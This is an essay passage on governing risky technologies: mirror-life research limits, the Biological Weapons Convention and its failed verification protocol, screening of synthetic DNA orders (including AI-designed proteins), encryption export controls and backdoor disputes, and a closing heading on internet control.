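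Scientists looked hard for dangers in recombinant DNA early on, but most of those they feared did not appear. This supports Collingridge's claim that early forecasts are unreliable, but the mistake did little lasting harm because NIH could relax its guidelines as evidence came in. Collingridge had advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. For mirror life, that advice favours a ban, since governments can lift a ban later but could not recall mirror bacteria that had spread around the world. The harm from a mistaken ban depends on how much useful research it stops.

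### Funders and governments respond

Support for a limit grew quickly. At a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, participants signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations of the *Science* paper that September. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium, though Charo noted that nobody could enforce one. In February 2026 a Chinese arms control association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, jointly called for international safeguards. A month later a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General warned that continued progress could lower the cost of making mirror life, allowing more people to attempt it. In its brief, the board proposes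 a global forum to define "red lines", according to United Nations University.

None of these statements binds a government. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have ruled out funding the creation of mirror life, while UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told the magazine he was disappointed by the lack of an immediate moratorium.

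Funders have unusual power over mirror-life research. Ireland reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and the work would need large sums for many years. Public agencies in the United States, China and the European Union paid for much of the early research, so a few funders could stop most of the work by refusing to pay for it.

States also have less reason to race for mirror life than they had to race for the atomic bomb, because a mirror bacterium that spread freely would threaten the country that made it. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so. A similar promise about the bomb in 1946 would have left the United States exposed to a rival that cheated, but developing mirror life in response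 to a rival would not protect the country.

### Where research should stop

Agreeing that nobody should make mirror bacteria is much easier than agreeing on the last permissible step before them. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, call the *Science* paper "strong but incomplete" because it includes too little about that step. They worry that some readers will take it to allow everything short of a living mirror cell, and others to forbid a large part of biochemistry. Two of the five researchers, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had signed the *Science* paper.

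Evans and colleagues propose five possible stopping points, at each of which scientists and the public would reassess the benefits and risks. The earliest is building an ordinary ribosome, the machine that makes proteins in a cell, from scratch. Stopping there would sacrifice a lot of useful research unrelated to mirror life. The latest would permit mirror bacteria that can't live outside a laboratory, which would leave very few safeguards if a researcher were careless. They see most promise in the mirror ribosome, because everyone would know if a scientist had made one and a mirror cell can't work without it. They suggest that it could be the prohibited step for now, but they don't commit to any stopping point.

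A physical scientist at RAND replied in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* that pauses for deliberation restrain only people who follow rules. Someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe could not do the basic research alone, so the best defence is for legitimate laboratories not to do it. A ban would have to begin well before the dangerous step, even if that meant giving up some medical benefits.

I find this argument persuasive about which way to err, but it doesn't establish how wide the gap must be. That depends on how hard the remaining steps are, which the workshop participants disagreed about. Some thought a mirror ribosome might be a red line, while others expected major obstacles beyond it. The argument does explain why timing matters. At present, preventing the harm requires little control, because a few funders can withhold money from a few laboratories. If published research made the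 remaining steps easy, the required control could rise towards the level of Bostrom's "easy nukes".

Any agreement would also need a way to check compliance. The British meeting noted that existing biological surveillance would not detect mirror life. MacKenzie and colleagues propose a test that uses fluorescent dyes to reveal the handedness of a cell's molecules, and suggest developing it on ordinary organisms.

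Accountability is as unsettled as it was in 1975. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, notes that philanthropies linked to concern about existential risk have been associated with much of the recent campaign. A small group has therefore framed the question again, although that doesn't make the warning wrong. One participant asked how the rest of the world could hold a dozen capable states to red lines those states had agreed among themselves. Two panellists cited the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. Countries kept to that treaty because they all benefited, which is encouraging about compliance but gives the other countries no way to contest where the red lines are drawn.

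### When one scientist breaks the rule

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. The edits crossed a line most scientists accepted between treating a patient and making changes that the patient's descendants would inherit. Charo thinks closer contact between regulators, academies and professional societies might have stopped him, though she adds that the case showed how hard it is to know what to watch for.

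Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Evans and colleagues still say the line has held for fifty years. This is generous, since He crossed it, but his example did not make the practice accepted medicine. The norm could recover because the direct risks fell on a handful of children. With mirror life, the first violation might do irreversible damage that punishing the scientist would not contain.

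## The Biological Weapons Convention and the screening of DNA orders

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. Nearly every country has joined it, but it has never had inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a member. Diplomats tried to add a system of checks in the 1990s and gave up in 2001. Governments have since settled on controlling something narrower, the companies that make DNA to order.

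### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I of the convention forbids members to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as testing a vaccine. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to spread them in war. It lists no specific germs or machines, so the ban also applies to organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972, including any designed with AI.

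The disadvantage is that inspectors can't observe purpose. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the same microbe can be useful in medicine, epidemic research and a weapon, and that a drug company's equipment can also produce agents for war. Quantity is a poorer guide than it is for nuclear material, because a country can grow a large stock of germs from a small sample. Biology therefore has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium that nuclear inspectors watch for.

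An older agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, partly avoids this problem. It bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession, and other countries are more likely to notice an attack than an intention. But many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and the protocol allowed them to stockpile weapons for that purpose.

### The Soviet violation

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, after concluding that such weapons had little military use. According to Vaynman and Volpe, it assumed that the Soviet Union would therefore have little reason to cheat. The negotiators left verification out of the convention because on-site inspections would have been "unacceptably intrusive to the Soviet Union". A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country or its ally may have a veto.

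The American assumption was wrong. Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially worked on vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat and the military's own laboratories employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The convention gave neither side a way to check what the other was doing, and Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly running a similar program.

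In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention.

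Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better than one with such serious compliance problems. This seems too harsh. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), analyst Richard Guthrie's record of recent talks, points out that biological weapons spread less than many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. The convention's effect is hard to measure, since the American military had given up the weapons before the treaty existed, and other governments may also have found them useless. But a norm against a weapon can restrain governments that are only mildly tempted by it, even if it fails to stop a determined one.

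### Why the verification protocol failed

In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their main biodefence laboratories and certain other facilities, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. That July the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

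The American government argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose secrets. Cheating was hard to detect because equipment suitable for making biological weapons had spread to "almost every corner of the world" (quoted in Vaynman and Volpe), and a visit to a declared plant would not reveal what was happening in an undeclared one. Nuclear inspectors had faced the same problem in Iraq, but they could look for traces of materials that have few innocent uses.

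Biotechnology companies lobbied strongly against inspections because they depended on trade secrets that rivals could copy. Biodefence laboratories had secrets of their own, because research on how to protect soldiers from disease can reveal which diseases they are not protected from. Such research can also look like a violation of the convention. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the United States had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, which officials defended as research into the threat.

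Members also quarrelled over export controls. Since 1985 the Australia Group, a group of mostly Western countries, had coordinated restrictions on the sale of equipment and materials that could be used for chemical or biological weapons. Iran and several other developing countries saw these restrictions as discrimination against members in good standing. The exporting countries wanted to keep deciding for themselves what to sell. This dispute had almost nothing to do with whether inspectors could recognise a weapons laboratory, so even perfect detection would not have settled it.

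### Did scientific progress close a window?

Vaynman and Volpe divide the history of biotechnology at 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. Peaceful and military work looked alike in both periods. But they rate civilian use as low before 1953, when inspectors would have seen few unrelated secrets, and as high afterward. That change puts biotechnology in the dead zone, where they expect arms control to fail. On this account, states could have accepted inspections before 1953 but missed the chance.

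The date is hard to defend. Vaynman and Volpe write that the important change was the ability to genetically engineer organisms, which arrived in 1973, and that American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982. The convention dates from 1972. If civilian use rose mainly after that, the negotiators were still working in the easier period, and their failure to agree on inspections counts against the theory. Vaynman and Volpe reply in part that the drafters could already see biology spreading through science and industry. But most of the companies that fought inspections in the 1990s did not exist in 1972. Soviet secrecy and the American belief that inspections weren't worth a fight kept them out of the convention.

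Progress probably made the mistake harder to correct, because by 2001 there were far more places to inspect and their owners had more to lose.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has intrusive inspections, even though chemistry, like biology, is widespread in civilian industry and a weapons plant can look like an ordinary one. Vaynman and Volpe explain that governments could persuade the chemical industry to cooperate because it was old and heavily regulated and had relatively few valuable secrets left. The treaty also lets the inspected side lock documents in a safe or cover sensitive equipment.

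This suggests that a technology can become easier to inspect once its industry has matured, and that biotechnology companies might one day object less to inspection. But violations would still be hard to detect, because nearly every dangerous microbe is also a legitimate subject of research. Chemical inspectors, by contrast, can look for specific substances that have almost no peaceful use.

### The working group in 2026

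In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to consider how to strengthen it, including verification, which had been off the agenda for two decades. Under the group's draft report, one new body would advise on scientific developments and another would help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. Verification would go to a further group for discussion, so inspectors would still be years away even if the members adopted the full draft.

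By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. That figure overstates how close the talks are to success, because the group works by consensus and the agreed paragraphs bind nobody unless the whole report passes. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the countries that had raised objections in recent sessions, while most others broadly supported the draft. In August the United States also questioned whether verification measures should be legally binding.

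Export controls were perhaps the most difficult subject, as they had been for decades. The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with a warning from UN Secretary-General António Guterres that AI and other advances are making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group had five days to finish. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

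Some delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. It contains no promise of peaceful cooperation, so members would not also have to bargain over export controls. But it covers only the use of biological weapons, so investigators would arrive only after an attack.

### DNA suppliers as a chokepoint

A treaty between states was never likely to stop a small private group, so some governments have turned to the supply of synthetic DNA. Researchers rarely make long pieces of DNA themselves, and instead send a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. If the company checks the order first, it can stop a customer from buying part of a dangerous virus without anyone inspecting the customer's laboratory.

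Suppliers ask what the customer is ordering and who the customer is. Software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. When it finds a match, staff look at the order more closely and check that the buyer has a legitimate reason for it. They can then ship it, refuse it or report it. American guidance also covers the final user, because a buyer may be ordering for someone else, and asks everyone involved to keep records of such transfers, as ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains. (ASPR is the part of the US health department that prepares for emergencies.)

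DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. In 2009, several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common procedure for screening sequences and customers. The US Department of Health and Human Services published a draft of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* the same year. Consortium members had a reputation to protect, but a company could save money by not joining and not screening its orders.

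Controlling the supply of DNA is less effective than controlling bomb material, because a laboratory with one copy of a gene can make billions more. Screening covers only the first purchase. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that researchers can also alter existing organisms without buying long pieces of synthetic DNA (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*).

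### From advice to conditions on funding

In 2024 the White House began using research funding to press suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) told federal agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy only from suppliers that screen. Suppliers could choose their own software and, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, could exempt sequences that match a dangerous organism but pose no known risk.

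The framework had little time to work. An executive order of 5 May 2025 instructed agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and will take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, finds the replacement considerably stricter than the original. Much of the new work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards.

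| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest stretch checked | 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who vouches for the screening | Suppliers themselves | NIST, which tests both software and suppliers |
| Desktop DNA machines | Rules on sales | Rules on sales, and new machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
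| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening services also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But the policy applies only to people and organisations that take federal money for the life sciences. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from anyone. A supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut those that do. Large American suppliers have therefore endorsed a law that would cover the whole market. NTI wants Congress to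 merge two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, for this purpose. It also notes that a future president could rewrite the policy, and that NIST's duties depend on money it may not get.

Industries rarely ask for regulation. This one has done so partly because its most careful companies currently pay for a safeguard that protects everyone. They may also hope to shape the rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, among the risks.

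### Rules outside the United States

The British government issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers in the European Union to screen orders and customers. If the Act passes in that form, it will cover private buyers, which the American policy does not.

Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening around the world without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers. This is plausible for companies that export a lot. But American rules give no leverage over suppliers that sell only at home or to countries without such rules, and those suppliers matter most to someone trying to avoid a check.

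### Cheaper DNA and desktop machines

In the early 2000s synthetic genes cost several dollars per letter. They now often cost less than ten cents per letter, which makes screening relatively more expensive. At $5 per letter, a gene of 1,000 letters costs $5,000, so an expert review costing $100 (an invented figure) adds only 2 per cent. At 8 cents per letter the gene costs $80, and the same review more than doubles the price. A company that skips the review therefore gains a bigger advantage than it would have twenty years ago.

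Desktop machines that print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory could bypass the supplier. The 2026 policy therefore puts the check into the machine. Gronvall worries about the many machines already in use, which the policy does not cover. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back or exchange them for newer models but doesn't require this. As in nuclear proliferation, the government is trying to move control from the product to the equipment that makes it. This can work while few companies build the machines, but each unrestricted machine already sold can print DNA without the check for as long as it works.

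### AI-designed proteins

Screening software has traditionally looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences. AI design tools can now propose proteins that have a rather different sequence from a natural protein but may do the same job, which makes similarity a less reliable warning.

In a Microsoft-led project published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested how serious this was. They used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs of the kind that suppliers use. The programs were good at recognising the natural proteins but missed many of the altered ones. The team kept the problem confidential while it worked with developers on a fix, as researchers often do with software flaws. After the updates, the programs caught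 an average of about 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

The study was done entirely on computers, without making any of the proteins, so the 97 per cent depends on software's predictions of which ones would function. Turning a protein into a usable weapon would also take much more work. The finding is still important because it shows that advances in AI had opened a gap in a safeguard, and that the people running the safeguard could close most of it within months. They could do so because a few programs serve much of the industry. If every supplier had used its own software, the researchers would have had to find, warn and persuade many more developers.

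It is less clear how long such repairs will keep working. Screening programs will increasingly have to predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, and biologists often can't tell a sequence's function from the sequence alone. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has tried another approach, called SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without degrading their function. A supplier could use the mark to learn where a design came from. But this works only if the design tool adds the mark, and people can already download tools that don't.

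### How much screening is enough?

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, would count as success by 2030. More than 80 per cent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or desktop machines for making it would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Reaching these targets would make an attack harder, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to make it hard to tell which suppliers would let a dangerous order through.

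This makes sense for security, but it weakens accountability. If the names of the weak suppliers are secret, customers and journalists can't put pressure on them, and the public has to trust that regulators are doing so. NIST's tests could reduce the problem if an independent body, such as a committee of Congress, saw the full results.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomes the 2026 policy but thinks that some of its key terms are vague and that the 50-nucleotide threshold still leaves room for abuse. Lowering the threshold would produce more false alarms, because shorter stretches of DNA are more likely to appear in harmless organisms as well as dangerous ones. If a supplier handled 100,000 orders a year, one of them from a would-be attacker, and its software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, staff would have to investigate about 1,000 innocent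 orders to find the dangerous one. After months of false alarms, they might well approve it by mistake.

The burden on legitimate research is hard to estimate before the policy takes effect. Esvelt expects much extra work for university biosafety officers. Because one researcher's mistake can count against a whole institution, cautious universities may impose stricter rules than the government does. Customer checks are also likely to be easiest for a well-known laboratory and hardest for a new company or a scientist at a little-known university abroad, even when they want the same harmless gene. Monrad and colleagues sensibly include cheap, easy access for legitimate customers among their targets, since scientists who find the approved suppliers slow will have a reason to look for others.

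Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She would put more resources into vaccines and into preparing hospitals for the next pandemic, natural or deliberate. These measures take longer to put in place than a screening rule, but they would also help against a pathogen that someone made without ordering any DNA, and would remain useful if desktop machines eventually made it easy to avoid the suppliers.

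## Government attempts to control encryption

Encryption turns a readable message into one that only a person with the right key can read. Anyone who has an encryption program can copy it for others, whereas a DNA supplier can refuse to ship a molecule. Governments and armies dominated the field until the 1970s, when academic researchers began publishing their own methods. The United States spent much of the 1990s trying to slow the spread of strong encryption and preserve police access to encrypted data. It relaxed most of its export controls on encryption in 2000, but governments are still trying to get access to encrypted data.

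### Keys and escrow

An encryption program scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure. The procedure can be public because the secrecy depends on the key, a secret number whose length is measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a computer could try every 40-bit key in one second, it would need about 18 hours for 56-bit keys and ten billion billion years for 128-bit keys. Spy agencies therefore benefit greatly when other people use short keys.

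With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that carries the message can't read it. Under key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of the key, or some means of recovering it, for the police to use with legal approval. Officials usually call this "key recovery" or "lawful access", and critics call it a "backdoor".

### Software as a munition

American law classed encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. A senior official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), said that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to hide information from the United States. From 1992 companies could easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, but not with much longer ones. Americans could use any encryption within the United States.

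In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for email. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. US export rules covered code on a disk but not the same code on paper. MIT Press published the PGP code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a newer version from thousands of printed pages and turned it back into a working program.

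### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise. Manufacturers would build secure telephones around the Clipper chip, which used a strong cipher designed by the National Security Agency, and the government would hold a key to every chip. Two agencies would each keep half of every key.

At the start of a call, the chip would send a short block of data containing its serial number and the key for that call, which was encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could read the serial number, collect the two halves of the chip's key from the agencies and decrypt the conversation. This was an early form of Bostrom's structured transparency, although both agencies belonged to the executive branch.

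In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T, found a way to defeat the Clipper chip's provision for police access. Each call included a block of data that the police needed to decrypt it. The receiving phone checked this block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate fake blocks until one passed. The call would then have the full protection of the government's cipher, and the police could not decrypt it.

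Engineers could have fixed that flaw, but the bigger problem was that using the chip was voluntary, and almost nobody except the government had a reason to buy it. Criminals could use other encryption, and foreign customers did not want telephones whose keys the US government held.

The administration then tried to promote escrow through the export rules. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery. *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) reported that by mid-1998 neither industry nor government had a design that met both the government's demands and users' security and cost requirements.

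### Bernstein and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the program, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper. It later dropped the claim about the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995.

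In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one in his favour. It held that the rules were a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the decision. The government argued that it was regulating what programs do, but Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations" (quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*).

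The ruling had less effect than its reputation suggests. The trial judge had suspended her own order against the rules in 1997 while the government appealed (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). That rehearing never took place, because the government changed the rules first. From January 2000, companies could export mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and anyone could post open source code online after notifying the government.

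### Why the controls failed

Because people could copy software freely, export rules could never keep strong encryption from a determined criminal or a foreign government. This had been obvious since the release of PGP, yet the rules lasted almost nine more years. Even though people could copy PGP, most found it too much trouble to use.

Foreign suppliers strengthened American companies' argument against export controls. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The Los Angeles Times' *Government Is Dealt Blow on Encryption Code Restraints* reported American executives' complaints that the rules kept them out of a growing market while criminals and terrorists could use programs developed overseas.

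Commercial demand was probably the most important cause. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption to do business, and by 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls. This commercial dependence is the entrenchment Collingridge described, although in this case it protected something useful.

The Bernstein case added pressure. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* explains that the panel's decision made the future of the export rules uncertain. Four months later, the administration announced that it would relax them. But the decision covered only source code, the human-readable form of a program, and companies mostly sold finished software. France, which had restricted encryption even at home, also relaxed its rules in 1999, without a comparable court ruling. That suggests the United States would eventually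 have given way even without the Bernstein decision.

The government had no good substitute to offer when the export rules came under attack, because escrow had security flaws. Those flaws don't explain why the limits on key length failed, since the limits didn't require escrow.

### What the controls achieved

The export rules had a large effect, though mostly on people who posed no threat. This complicates the conclusion people often draw from this history, that governments can't control software. In the mid-1990s Netscape, then the leading web browser, came in a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. Many Americans used the weak version too, because it was easier to download. In 1995 a French student broke one of its 40-bit keys in eight days with borrowed computers.

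Abelson and colleagues noted in 1998 that most internet email was still unencrypted and that most American mobile calls had no strong encryption. Government rules were only part of the reason, since many users didn't know or care about encryption. But the rules made companies either maintain two versions of a product or settle for the weaker one, and ordinary traffic remained easy for governments to read for several more years.

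The weakness also remained after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers found that roughly a third of secure websites still accepted the short keys of the export era, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

Denying a program to everyone who wants it is therefore much harder than influencing which program most people use. Most people accept whatever comes with their phone, and the companies that make those choices are few and easy to find. (The copying of AI model weights raises a similar question.)

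### Britain and Apple

Apple could switch off its own encryption for a whole country, which no central organization could do with PGP. Its optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to most iCloud data, including backups, on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the data even under a court order. Without the feature, Apple holds many of those keys and can hand over the data they unlock.

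In early 2025 the British government gave Apple a "technical capability notice", a secret order to maintain the ability to provide access to users' data. A court filing confirmed that the order covered iCloud users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple withdrew its Advanced Data Protection feature in Britain that February, saying it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would. American officials protested. Privacy International, a campaign group that is itself suing over the notices, says in its chronology *PI Apple TCN Challenge* that Britain reportedly replaced the order with one covering only British users, and that Apple filed a new challenge in August 2026.

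On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that the British government had served Apple with a secret encryption notice. The government had refused to confirm or deny the notice for almost two years. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal will consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice is lawful. Users outside Britain could still turn the feature on in late November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

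Britain has therefore got much of what it wanted at home without a new backdoor. British users lost the stronger encryption, so their backups are now about as exposed as those of people who never turned it on. Suspects who know this can encrypt files with another program before uploading them, but many won't bother. Martin notes that technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued similarly in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services after learning that an access scheme existed.

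### Scanning messages in the European Union

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to look for child sexual abuse material, even in end-to-end encrypted chats. This would have relied on client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks pictures before encrypting them or after decrypting them. This leaves the encryption intact but gives the scanning software access to the messages.

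The European Parliament rejected the idea in 2023, and the member states dropped it after years of argument (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The draft law still applies to encrypted services but creates no duty to decrypt messages or provide access to them (Council of the EU, 2026).

The remaining dispute is mainly about messages without end-to-end encryption, which providers may scan if they choose. The temporary law that allowed this lapsed on 3 April 2026, after Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it (eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*). In July, the member states restored it until April 2028 and accepted Parliament's amendment excluding end-to-end encrypted messages (CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026)).

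At least nine governments want the permanent law to let providers search for known images, new images and grooming, according to a leaked German cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Parliament wants searches limited to known images and to specific users, with a judge's approval. In an open letter, nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026). The seventh round of talks ended in December without agreement, according to BRF's *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch*.

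### Can only the police have access?

The law-enforcement case begins with powers most people already accept. A British government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and argued that "the online world is no different". Police can't force their way into an encrypted backup as they can into a house, so a design decision in California can make a British court's warrant ineffective. The spokesperson added that such decisions should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". The need for access is particularly strong for child abuse images, which may be the only evidence that could lead police to a victim.

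Cryptographers reply that nobody knows how to build a means of access that only the right people can use. Abelson and colleagues point out that the government's requirements cause much of the danger, whatever the design. Access has to be secret from the user, which rules out the audits that businesses rely on to catch abuse. It has to cover everyone, which creates a store of keys worth an enormous effort to steal. And it has to work within hours at any time of day, so the keys can't be kept in a bank vault. Splitting the keys between agencies makes theft harder but leaves all three requirements in place.

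Their report deliberately left out how much access would help the police, so it can't show that the risks outweigh the benefits. But later events support its warning. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in a Greek phone network to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into phone companies and copied information related to court-ordered surveillance. Some of the same officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

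Other governments would also want to use the same backdoor. China's counter-terrorism law already requires internet companies to help with decryption, and a company that had built a backdoor for Britain could no longer tell China that none existed.

Police have alternatives to key escrow. In 2020 French investigators hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and the messages led to more than 6,500 arrests. Hacking is slower and less certain than using an escrowed key, and it gives police a reason to keep software flaws secret. But the expense discourages them from hacking everyone.

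### When less control is better

Many security experts and civil liberties groups think it was good that the 1990s controls failed. Encryption mostly prevents crime, and it now protects bank transfers, medical records and power networks, as well as journalists' sources and dissidents' plans.

That makes encryption very different from a pathogen and complicates the inequality R ≤ C ≤ T. If the aim is to stop every criminal from communicating in secret, the required control, R, is close to Bostrom's panopticon, because the police would have to know what runs on every computer. If the aim is to read most suspects' backups, R is much lower, because a few companies hold the data. But T, the most control that outsiders can hold to account, is also low, because a government that can read its citizens' messages can watch the opposition. Britain's notice shows how difficult it is to hold such power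 to account, because the government tried to hide even the notice's existence from voters.

The inequality also leaves out the harm that control does. Short keys and stored keys expose innocent people to thieves and foreign spies, even when officials are honest. Even if a government could control encryption and be held accountable for doing so, the control might do more harm than it prevented. Where the window should be therefore depends on what a technology protects as well as what it threatens.

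Supporters of this argument sometimes overlook that some children will suffer abuse that a scan or a warrant would have revealed. Nobody can count these children because the evidence is encrypted. A society could reasonably accept more risk to everyone's data to find more of them. Targeted searches approved by a judge are easier to defend on this ground than scanning everyone, and easier to withdraw if they go wrong. Weak encryption is hard to withdraw, and export-era keys were still found on working websites fifteen years after the policy ended.

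## National control of the internet

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that have agreed to carry one another's data. A government that controls the cables can stop a message from arriving, even if encryption hides its contents. China's censors usually delete the posts they object to within a day, and in 2026 Iran cut off nearly its whole population for almost three months. In the 1990s, many of the people who built or studied the internet believed that no state could control it.

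### Why the network seemed ungovernable

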